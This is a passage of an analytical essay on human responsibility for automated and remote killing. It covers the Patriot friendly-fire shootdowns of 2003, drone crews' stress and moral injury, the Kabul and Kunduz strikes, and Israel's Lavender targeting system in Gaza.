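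Patriot batteries succeeded in their main job in 2003, defending against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that in 30 days they engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. The Board described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and thought it was designed for heavy missile attacks, which did not occur in this war.

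The ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles affects how far a crew should trust a missile symbol. Suppose the software wrongly labels one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 flights it produces 41 false missiles, and with only nine real ones, about four in five missile symbols are false. If an enemy instead fired 1,000 missiles while 1,000 friendly aircraft were flying, the same software would produce about one false symbol for every 1,000 real ones, and a crew could sensibly trust the symbol.

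### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in Britain), two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. The second was descending through 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both men aboard. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's screen had shown the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards the Patriot crew. The system queried the track and got no reply, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, launched the missile.

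The RAF's board of inquiry found several reasons for the mistake. The battery's stored criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land matched them. The board thought the criteria should have covered only the threat from Iraq. The aircraft's transponder also had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and no warning appeared in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft could also identify themselves with a second, unencrypted set of codes, but nobody had loaded these into the battery's equipment. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although they would have made no difference if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

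The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, pointed out that the one means they had left of identifying the aircraft failed.

The batteries' operating mode is less certain. Hawley blamed both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence did not state the mode, but it described a crew who decided whether to engage and then launched, which sounds more like approving a launch than failing to veto one. If so, the crew were in the loop, and Singer was wrong to say that they had only a veto.

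The crew also had more time than Cummings or Singer suggested. Cummings's figure of ten seconds may refer to the last stage of an automatic engagement, while the British board's figure of one minute covers the whole decision. The board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But to the crew, the aircraft appeared to be an approaching missile, and if it had been one, waiting could have killed them.

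### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 bombed a Patriot radar. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported that the pilot was responding to a Patriot that had mistakenly tracked his fighter. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. He had no missile software choosing his targets, but he made much the same mistake as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and he too could say that he had seemed to be under threat.

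Lieutenant Nathan White flew an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. UPI (2003) reported that avoiding Patriots was one of the main concerns in his last email home. By then, commanders had put launchers on standby because of the loss of the Tornado, so a battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thought commanders wanted a second look before each engagement.

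Just after midnight on 2 April, White and another pilot were near Karbala, south of Baghdad, on their way back to the ship. One battery reported an incoming missile to the battalion's command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and judged itself to be the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quoted US Central Command, which ran the war, as finding that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident".

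Agreement between two radars is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Hawley wrote that investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. If the same interference affected both batteries, the second report repeated the first error and did not confirm the track.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes what the second crew saw. Riggs, a Texas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion, relied on unnamed Army sources for his account of that night. They told him the symbol looked more credible than any false track the crew had seen before. The display showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position.

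The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare the launchers. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so making a launcher ready caused it to fire. The director either did not know this or forgot it. According to Central Command's summary, the command centre instead ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's version is more convincing because Riggs had reported the same sequence 13 years earlier.

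The two accounts also differ about what was on the screen. Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley thought the radar was showing a missile where there was nothing, and that the interceptor's own seeker searched for it and found the F/A-18. The difference matters for judging the crew. The soldiers could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the launch came before anyone had checked. The check would probably have exposed the mistake if they were tracking the jet, but a false track might have shown a false speed too.

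Investigators had little chance of settling this because, according to Riggs, none of the Patriot battalion's data recorders was working. The Vincennes investigators had been able to compare testimony with tapes.

### Too little time or too little training

Under management by exception, a crew that is still undecided when time runs out has in effect agreed to fire. Suppose the software labels 100 friendly aircraft as missiles, and the crew can finish checking only 30 of them in time. If the battery fires unless someone objects, it will shoot at the other 70. If it fires only with approval, and the crew approve only what they have checked, it will shoot at none of them. But at the same checking speed, requiring approval would also let 70 of every 100 real missiles through.

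A veto also leaves poor evidence of what people thought, because when nobody uses it, an investigator cannot tell whether the crew agreed, were still checking or had looked away.

The F/A-18 shootdown is the better documented of the two as a case of management by exception, but nobody in the chain of command simply let a countdown expire. While the launchers were on standby, the system would not fire if nobody acted. After the director's order, it would fire unless someone stopped it. He seems to have believed that he could still decide whether to fire, when he could only veto. Keeping the launchers on standby was a reasonable way for commanders to buy time, but it failed because an officer did not understand, or did not remember, how standby worked with the automatic mode.

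Lack of time and lack of training therefore need different remedies. If a crew needs 15 seconds to check a track and has only ten, being cautious will not help. The Army has to change what happens by default, detect targets earlier or narrow the criteria so that fewer aircraft trigger an alarm. A crew with a minute may have enough time to check but no reason to do so. The Ministry of Defence found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also found that the training of the crew who shot down the Tornado had focused on generic threats instead of on identifying false alarms. By contrast, volunteers in experiments on automation bias came to trust a machine without being trained to do so.

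Two episodes that Riggs reported show each remedy working. On the night White died, his companion's aircraft also appeared as a missile on the screen of a battery about 100 miles further south. That crew had more time, and its officers examined the flight data and did not fire, despite orders to launch. The next day, the crew of the battery involved in White's death saw 15 missiles on its screen at once and lost contact with the command centre. The crew had the authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. The officers had no more time than before, and holding fire would have been disastrous if the missiles had been real.

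Hawley doubted that training could solve the whole problem. The general who asked him to investigate had described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People watch poorly when nothing happens for hours, and they need time to understand a situation they have not been following. Hawley concluded that it was unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He still accepted that a mass attack by ballistic missiles would require automation, because people would be overwhelmed if they had to approve each shot.

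### What changed afterwards

The quickest remedy was to take the decision to fire away from Patriot crews. After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. Hawley wrote that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky there were no more missiles to shoot down. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

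The Defense Science Board wanted the Army to give operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for safe return corridors for aircraft and better sharing of information between air-defence systems. The encrypted transponder system had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its transponder with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of transponder failure.

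Giving operators more control suits a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. It is harder to do in the wars the Board expected, in which Patriot would face missiles and hostile aircraft at once and crews would have more to check in less time. Narrower criteria and working transponders would help in both cases, because they would leave crews fewer false alarms to judge.

The Army accepted that the system could be wrong. It added oversight to the kill chain, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught soldiers to question the software's classifications. Hawley did not think this was enough. Training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they had mastered this one. In tests of new software, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes, especially when events departed from the script. He argued that a poorly trained crew leaves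 an automated weapon fully automatic in practice, even if the rules require "positive human control" and someone is sitting at the console.

### Who answered for the deaths

Nobody was punished for shooting down the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, a US military news story of May 2004, reported that Central Command had concluded that the Patriot crew followed the rules of engagement, and that investigators had found no negligence. According to McCarthy, the RAF board did not fault the soldiers either. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

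That is a fair description of the causes, but it does not settle who was to blame. The RAF board listed the rules of engagement among the contributory factors. If the crew's defence is that they obeyed bad rules, the next question is who wrote those rules, and who sent a battery to war before its communications equipment had arrived. Neither country's published findings named those people.

In White's case, NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The Washington Post reported that a Central Command spokeswoman said "no disciplinary action was warranted". Yet Hawley wrote that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missiles. Hawley called this hindsight and thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army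 trained them to do.

His defence of the director is strong but incomplete. It is fair to ask an officer who gives an order about live launchers why he did not know what it would do. The director's training is a good reason to blame him less, and also to question the senior officers who chose automatic mode and decided how to prepare people for it. They had more time to think than he did. The Army had reduced Patriot crews' experience and training after the Gulf War. A specialist on the Army's investigation later told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

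There were also more recent warnings. Riggs cited an internal Army report that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, and that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. In Kuwait, Riggs's crew watched an employee of Raytheon, which made the Patriot, burst into the battalion's operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers then said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

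White's father, Dennis, a former Air Force pilot, complained about the people who had failed to pass such warnings on to aircrews. He did not hold the soldiers responsible and told Riggs that he wished he could talk to them. He worried that junior soldiers would become scapegoats for technical faults, a danger that the anthropologist Madeleine Elish later called the "moral crumple zone". The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* records no comparable complaint from the families of the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, only their request that the ministry release no further details.

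How responsible the soldiers felt is unknown. Riggs described the crews as euphoric after the launch, because their screens showed that they had destroyed a missile. They did not know that anyone had died, so they could not feel guilty about it. This explains their mood more simply than a moral buffer does, since a moral buffer would require them to know, or at least suspect, that they had killed someone.

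McCarthy deliberately avoided assigning blame, following his supervisor Nancy Leveson, an engineer who believes blame undermines safety. This is reasonable in an inquiry meant to prevent future accidents, since people who fear punishment have a reason to hide what they did. But someone else then has to decide whether anyone should be held accountable for the accident under investigation.

White's widow, Akiko, sued Raytheon in 2007, alleging that the company had designed Patriot negligently and knew that it often mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. Raytheon replied that the Army had known about and accepted the system's limitations, and that the Army's operators could have prevented the shootdown by following procedures. It also pointed out that an airborne radar aircraft had been correctly tracking White as friendly, but that the military had not connected Patriot to the rest of its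 air defences. To use the government contractor's defence, Raytheon would have to produce Patriot's specifications and design drawings.

The Secretary of the Army then claimed that the technical details, the rules of engagement and the battery's orders were state secrets. Judge Stearns (2008), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information, but dismissed the suit because he saw no way for Raytheon to defend itself fairly without the secret material. The Army was not a defendant, so the court never had to decide how much of the fault lay with the company and how much with the officers who deployed its product.

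## Drone crews who kill from a distance and watch the result

The crew of an armed drone usually knows at once that it has killed someone, unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who saw symbols on a screen and did not know at first. A pilot flies the aircraft, a sensor operator aims the camera and the laser that guides the missile, and an intelligence coordinator works with them. They may be 7,000 miles from the person they kill, but they may have watched him for days, and they often keep watching after the missile hits. If distance alone weakens conscience, it should do so in these crews.

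### The cubicle warrior

In 2010 the Dutch researchers Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est called the drone operator a "cubicle warrior" and argued that nobody could reasonably hold him responsible for his decisions. They held that a person is responsible for an act only if he does it voluntarily and knows, or should know, what he is doing. They thought that controls resembling a video game teach operators to see the enemy as less than human, and that an operator who no longer grasps what happens to the people he hits lacks the knowledge that responsibility requires. *Drone Personnel* (2017) quotes their description of crews as "morally disengaged" and notes that Hannah Arendt discussed similar worries about distance in 1963.

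Royakkers and van Est expected technology to make this worse. Designers might replace video with abstract images to spare operators stress, and an operator could then kill real people while believing he was playing a game. Machines would also combine information faster than he could check it. Software might even advise him on the ethics of a strike. They had in mind the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed in 2007 to stop weapons from breaking the laws of war.

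They cited Cummings's 2006 article for the claim that such a governor could become a moral buffer, because the operator could tell himself that the machine had decided. Her article appeared a year before Arkin's proposal, so they applied her idea to governors themselves. That is reasonable, but unlike the systems Cummings described, a governor blocks attacks instead of recommending them. An operator who obeys its warning kills nobody, so the risk comes when it gives no warning. He may then assume that the strike is lawful and stop looking for reasons against it.

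They also went further than Cummings, who feared that people would feel less responsible, and concluded that operators cannot fairly be held responsible for what they do. Their own definition counts against this, since it includes what a person should know. An operator who has stopped thinking of the figures on his screen as people can still reasonably be expected to know that they are.

Royakkers and van Est's argument about speed resembles Adams's, although they did not cite him. They used the Vincennes incident to suggest that automated systems can force a decision before commanders are ready. The incident is a poor example because Aegis did not force Captain Rogers to fire.

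Royakkers and van Est's evidence that operators are indifferent includes two quotations from Singer's book. In one, a young drone pilot compares his work to a video game. In the other, the most callous remark in the article, a man says that killing people is like squashing an ant. They present him as a cubicle warrior, but he was Steven Green, an American infantryman who killed at close range in Iraq. He was telling the journalist Andrew Tilghman about shooting a man at a checkpoint. A court later convicted Green of raping an Iraqi girl and murdering her and her family.

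The article also mentions crews who are troubled by what they see on screen, and by driving home after a day of killing to help their children with homework. These crews would have no reason to be troubled if they thought they were playing a game.

### What a crew can see

Moving further from a target usually makes a soldier safer and reduces what he can see, but a drone crew can watch its target closely from a safe distance. An artillery crew ten miles from a village sees nothing of the people in it, while a Reaper crew on another continent can watch a man leave his house, meet his friends and come home to his children. Grossman's scale ranks killing by range and would put the drone crew at the far end.

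Jean Otto, an epidemiologist who studied Air Force pilots' health, made the same point about crewed aircraft. Truthdig's *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots* quotes her as saying that drone pilots may stare at the same piece of ground for days and "witness the carnage", whereas pilots of crewed aircraft leave as soon as they can. So pilots of crewed aircraft may know less about what they have done, even though they are physically closer to it.

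But a crew can see a man clearly and still misjudge him. The camera may show him loading containers into a car but not what is in them. After watching him for hours, the crew may feel that they know him, and if they started with a wrong idea about him, each new errand can seem to confirm it.

In February 2010 a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through the Afghan province of Uruzgan. Analysts in Florida watching the same video reported children among the passengers, but the crew played this down. American helicopters then attacked the convoy and killed as many as 23 civilians. Although the crew had watched the convoy for hours, Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the Army, called its reporting inaccurate and unprofessional.

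### Post-traumatic stress and other diagnoses

Wayne Chappelle, an Air Force psychologist, led several surveys of drone crews. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) reported on 1,084 pilots, sensor operators and intelligence coordinators, about 49 percent of those in the units surveyed. Of these, 47 (4.3 percent) described symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which is at the low end of the 4 to 18 percent estimated for troops returning from deployment.

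Operators with more than two years in the post were 2.6 times as likely to meet the criteria as those with less, and those who worked more than 50 hours a week were 2.4 times as likely as those who worked fewer. Longer exposure to killing could explain this, but so could exhaustion. The survey had no question about what each person had witnessed, and a quarter of the participants had deployed to combat before joining a drone unit, which may have caused some of their symptoms.

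*Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) seems to use the same survey, with ten more participants, so the two articles should not count as independent evidence. About 11 percent of crew members reported high distress. The stressors they complained of most were too few staff, extra administrative work, rotating shifts and long hours.

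An earlier survey, in 2010, found 5 percent of 670 drone operators at high risk of PTSD, compared with 2 percent of airmen at the same bases who had no combat role. On the same measure, the later survey found 1.6 percent of operators at high risk. Between the two surveys, the Air Force had placed psychologists in some drone units, which may have helped. But the first survey was on paper and the second online, and most of the crews answered neither.

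Medical records don't depend on who answers a survey, but they miss people who never see a doctor. Psychiatric News (2013) reported that Otto and Bryant Webber compared the records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft from 2003 to 2011, and found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses. According to Time, the unadjusted rate was 60 percent higher among drone pilots, and the gap disappeared once Otto and Webber adjusted for age, deployments, time in service and earlier mental health problems. Adjusting for earlier problems is debatable, because if drone work had caused some of them, the adjustment would hide part of the effect.

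Air Force records from October 2003 to June 2019 cover more people. The table compares each group with all other Air Force occupations, adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and number of deployments. A ratio of 1 means the group had new diagnoses at the same rate as those occupations.

| Group | People | Mental or behavioural health problems | Sleep disorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed | 13,384 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
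| Drone pilots | 2,687 | 0.44 | 1.32 |
| Other drone crew | 6,793 | 0.97 | 1.10 |

Both groups of pilots look healthy compared with the rest of the Air Force, but the drone pilots' rate was about 40 percent higher than the other pilots'. The remaining crew members, who watch much the same video as the drone pilots, had more than twice the drone pilots' rate. Their rate of PTSD was 32 percent higher than that of other occupations.

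Much of the difference between pilots and other crew probably arises because pilots pass stricter medical tests and are reluctant to report symptoms, since a mental health diagnosis grounds them, often for months. Army records show that diagnosis rates can be misleading. Enlisted Army drone operators were 34 percent less likely than other soldiers to be diagnosed with PTSD, but they were also 35 percent less likely to be screened for it. Those who took the screening questionnaire scored about the same as other soldiers.

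### Guilt and moral injury

PTSD is a poor measure of a troubled conscience, because a person can develop it after a car crash that was nobody's fault. Psychologists use the term "moral injury" for the lasting guilt, shame or anger that people can feel after they do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their own moral standards. A pilot can suffer moral injury even after a strike that every lawyer in the chain of command approved.

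*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) studied 715 members of Air Force drone crews who had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019) reports that about 6 percent (44 people) met the criteria for PTSD, and that two of the predictors were the number of events in which bystanders died and a sense of shared responsibility for a bystander's death.

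The second predictor is direct evidence that some crew members felt partly responsible for a death thousands of miles away, which diagnoses alone do not measure. Those who felt responsible were more likely to have PTSD, but the feeling may not have caused the illness, because PTSD itself can make people blame themselves unreasonably. The 2019 figure of 6 percent is not comparable with the earlier 4.3 percent because it leaves out everyone who had seen nothing traumatic.

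Cambridge Judge Business School's *‘Cubicle’ warriors* (2021) describes a study of the personal diaries of 43 Air Force members involved in drone warfare. The members had not written the diaries for the researchers, which matters because people in the military rarely talk about their feelings. The diaries express moral emotions, including ambivalence about killing remotely, so working through a screen does not prevent such feelings. The study cannot show how common they are, because people who keep diaries may reflect on their work more than their colleagues do.

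Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer and philosopher who had flown the Predator, asked both whether crews have moral feelings and whether they use moral judgement. He drew on interviews with drone crews for *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare* (2021) and his book *Is Remote Warfare Moral?* (2022). Chapa argued that orders and rules leave crews with real decisions, such as whether to fire now or wait until other people have moved away. He described crews who questioned or delayed strikes because of what they saw. Even after launch, the sensor operator has a few seconds to steer a laser-guided missile away from people, because it follows the spot he is pointing at.

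Chapa's cases contradict the claim that remote crews cannot be responsible for their strikes, since a crew that can refuse a strike for good reasons can also be at fault for carrying it out. The cases do not show how often crews refuse when they should. Interviewees tend to remember the occasions when they behaved well, and Chapa was a colleague who obviously sympathized with them. The Uruzgan crew used the same kind of equipment and exercised poor judgement.

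### Why distress is a poor guide to judgement

A crew's suffering does not prove that it takes killing seriously. Suppose a careless crew kills a family, sees the bodies and suffers for years, while a careful crew kills the fighter it was looking for and sleeps well. A survey of symptoms would find more distress in the careless crew. Guilt comes after the decision, so it can improve only later decisions, and it may not improve those either. Almost a third of the operators who did not meet the criteria for PTSD had at least moderate trouble sleeping, which Chappelle and colleagues warned could impair attention and decision-making.

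A lack of distress is just as hard to interpret. An operator may seem calm because he does not care, but also because he is confident that the strike saved soldiers' lives, has good friends in his unit, or does not want the Air Force to know how he feels. He may also be one of the crew members who never learn who they killed.

A better test would look at what crews do before they fire. Researchers could use the Air Force's video and radio recordings of strikes to compare how often crews with clear and poor views notice civilians, ask for more time or call off an attack. If a clear view makes crews more careful, that would support Cummings's concern about interfaces and give less reason to worry about distance.

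### Kabul and Kunduz

Two American attacks on civilians in Afghanistan, one by a drone and one by a crewed aircraft, had different outcomes for the people involved.

On 26 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. American forces expected another attack and had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August they followed one for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers he and his colleagues loaded into the car held water. A Reaper drone fired a missile at the car in the courtyard of his home, killing Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called it a "righteous strike". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after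 a New York Times investigation.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found no violation of the law, including the law of war. He called the strike an honest mistake and attributed it to errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes). The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but Said thought the child was easy to miss. He recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to challenge the others' assumptions.

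Said left discipline to commanders. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked Generals Kenneth McKenzie and Richard Clarke for advice, and in December he accepted their recommendation to punish nobody. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby blamed a breakdown in process, not negligence, misconduct or poor leadership. McKenzie had commanded American forces in the region during the strike and had called himself "fully responsible" for it. He was therefore helping to judge his own command, as Crist had done after the Vincennes shootdown.

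On 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship shelled a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz for about half an hour and killed 42 people. Its crew was looking for a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. According to US Central Command's investigation, the aircraft had taken off in a hurry without a list of protected sites, and its data link had failed. After the aircraft moved away from a suspected missile threat, the target's coordinates led its sensors to an open field, so the crew chose the nearest large building that roughly fitted a verbal description. When the aircraft returned to its original position, its instruments pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept to the one it had already chosen.

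The crew also sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters just before firing. Staff there had the list of protected sites but did not realize that the coordinates matched a site on it.

Central Command announced in April 2016 that 16 people, including a general, had received administrative punishments ranging from retraining and letters of reprimand to removal from command. Its head, General Joseph Votel, said some of them had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. He said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Nobody faced a court martial, and MSF said the punishments were too light for the harm done.

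The investigators' findings explain the different outcomes without reference to distance. They found that people had broken the rules in Kunduz but not in Kabul. The gunship also fired 211 shells at a building nobody was shooting from, whereas the Kabul team fired one missile at what it took for a car bomb. One can still doubt that the team misread a man's errands for eight hours without negligence. Said's finding of confirmation bias does not settle the question, because a person can be careless in failing to question a belief.

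The cases are also a poor comparison of killing from near and far. The AC-130's crew flew over Kunduz at night and saw the hospital through sensors and screens, much as a drone crew would have. Some of those punished were on the ground or at headquarters. The dead in Kunduz included staff of a famous international organisation that could press for answers, and different commanders decided on punishment six years apart. A remote crew was central to the failure in the Uruzgan attack, yet General Stanley McChrystal reprimanded or admonished six officers in Afghanistan. He had to ask the Air Force to look into the Nevada crew separately.

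To isolate the effect of remoteness, a researcher would need to compare many strikes by drones and crewed aircraft under the same commanders and rules. The closest thing to such a collection is a set of more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths, which the journalist Azmat Khan and the New York Times obtained in 2021. The assessments came mostly from the air war in Iraq and Syria, in which both drones and crewed aircraft took part. None of the records they received contained a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action, which suggests that discipline is rare for crews of either kind of aircraft.

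## Israel's Lavender system and the approval of targets in Gaza

The American team in Kabul watched one car for about eight hours and still misjudged its driver. In Gaza two years later, an Israeli intelligence officer spent, by his own account, about 20 seconds on each person a computer program marked as a suspected militant. He was one of six officers whose accounts the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) published in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call.

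The war began on 7 October 2023, when attackers led by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, killed around 1,200 people in Israel. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), a review of a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, reports that more than 73,000 Palestinians have been killed in Gaza since then. That total does not separate fighters from civilians.

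Abraham cites a 2021 book in which the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, had proposed before the war a machine to remove the "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Adams had feared that people would be unable to keep up with war, but the commander treated this limit as an engineering problem, even though a person is supposed to exercise judgement when approving a target.

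### From a score to a strike

The officers described three programs. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender rates people. The third, "Where's Daddy?", alerts the military when a marked person returns home, as The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* explains.

The Jerusalem Post, citing a Washington Post investigation, reported that Israel developed Lavender in 2020 and that it scores how likely each person is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appearing in Hamas files, or often changing address and phone number can raise the score. greatreporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that people in a devastated territory may move repeatedly or borrow a relative's phone to survive.

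The legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they said that its scores run from 1 to 100 and come from positive-unlabelled learning. The program starts with a small group of confirmed militants and treats everyone else as unknown, then scores the unknown people by how closely their data resemble the militants'. A high score therefore means that someone's data resemble a militant's, and a fighter's brother may well phone the same people and visit the same houses as the fighter.

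Somebody has to choose the score above which a person counts as a suspect. Suppose 20,000 people score above 80 and 5 percent of them are not militants, so 1,000 people are listed by mistake. Lowering the threshold to 70 adds 17,000 people, a quarter of whom are not militants. About 14 percent of the list, or 5,250 of 37,000 people, are now mistakes, but an officer who remembers the earlier test still expects 5 percent. Rehak said the military lowered the threshold on days when it had aircraft ready and had run out of targets. He and Woodcock relied heavily on Abraham's reporting, so their paper does not independently confirm it.

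According to the officers, an officer briefly checked a marked name, mainly to make sure the target was male. When the tracking program showed that the man was home, usually at night with his family, the air force bombed the house. TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* reports that aircraft used unguided bombs against junior suspects to save more expensive weapons. The military would therefore spare a junior suspect in a high-rise, because killing him there required a precise bomb, but could destroy a building of a few floors with everyone in it.

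The tracking could fail even when Lavender had marked the right man. A soldier in the 2026 documentary *NAZA* remembered a photograph of a man with his two young daughters. According to greatreporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), the soldier said that the father had gone out and left his phone behind when the military bombed the flat, and that both girls died. Lavender's error rate does not include such cases. If 90 percent of marked men are militants and the tracking is right 80 percent of the time, 72 of every 100 strikes will hit the intended militant.

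Another program estimated whether civilians had left an area. TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*, also citing the Washington Post, describes its use in deciding whether to bomb 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software compared the number of active phones with the estimated population and indicated that bombing could proceed if less than 25 percent of the people seemed to remain. It did not account for children without phones, or for phones that were switched off or had no signal. If 400 of 1,000 residents stayed and the software detected phones for only half of them, it would estimate that 20 percent remained and indicate that bombing could proceed. Even with a perfect count, the threshold would allow bombing with almost 250 of those residents still in the area.

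The best-known figure for the Gospel's speed comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, who said that the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the system produced 100 in a day during the fighting of May 2021. That rate alone cannot account for the bombing of 2023. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported in mid-December that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets since 7 October, which is over 320 a day. Either the Gospel had become much faster or many targets came from elsewhere, such as older lists and troops on the ground.

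### Twenty seconds for each name

+972 Magazine reported that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war, and that the army let officers adopt its lists without thoroughly checking why the system had selected those people. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, so ten officers could finish in less than three eight-hour shifts.

Nobody has shown that the military did exactly this much reviewing. The 37,000 figure was the list's peak size, the 20 seconds comes from one officer's description of his own routine, and some people on the list may never have reached a reviewer. Other officers may have taken longer, especially later in the war.

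The calculation is more useful for judging whether the haste was necessary. At ten minutes a name, the whole list would take about 6,170 hours, which 100 analysts could finish in eight working days. The officer also said he reviewed dozens of targets a day, but 60 reviews of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes, though he may have had other duties. The Patriot crews of 2003 had little time because they thought a missile was coming towards them, whereas a suspect asleep at home would often be there the next night. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that lists like Lavender's could be a useful start if the military employed enough analysts to examine each name further.

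The officers said that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, which would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people it marked were marked in error. This estimate assumes that the error rate in an internal test held for the whole list, whatever the threshold, and that the testers could tell who was a militant. Nobody has published how many of the people marked in error Israel killed. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, in *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını*, a summary of a 2026 investigation by +972, wrongly presents the 3,700 as a result of the army's own audit.

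A quick check of a target's sex would catch few of these errors, because it would reject a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake but pass every wrongly marked man. By Douer and Meyer's measure, an officer who approves nearly every name contributes almost nothing. The man who did the 20-second reviews likewise said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

### What the officers said about themselves

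This remark is a rare description of a moral buffer from the inside, but it is about how much the soldier contributed, not whether he felt responsible. He could have believed that he added nothing to a decision and still felt guilty about it. The remark also does not show simple automation bias, because Abraham reported that staff knew about the errors and approved the names anyway, under rules that did not require them to look further. Their knowledge of the errors makes them harder to excuse, and whoever permitted this is also implicated.

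Another officer came closer to describing Cummings's moral buffer. He said that everyone in his unit, himself included, had lost people on 7 October, and added: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." His remark fits Cummings's idea if he meant that killing troubled him less because the machine had chosen the target. He may instead, or also, have meant that he trusted a program more than a grieving colleague, which is a judgement about accuracy.

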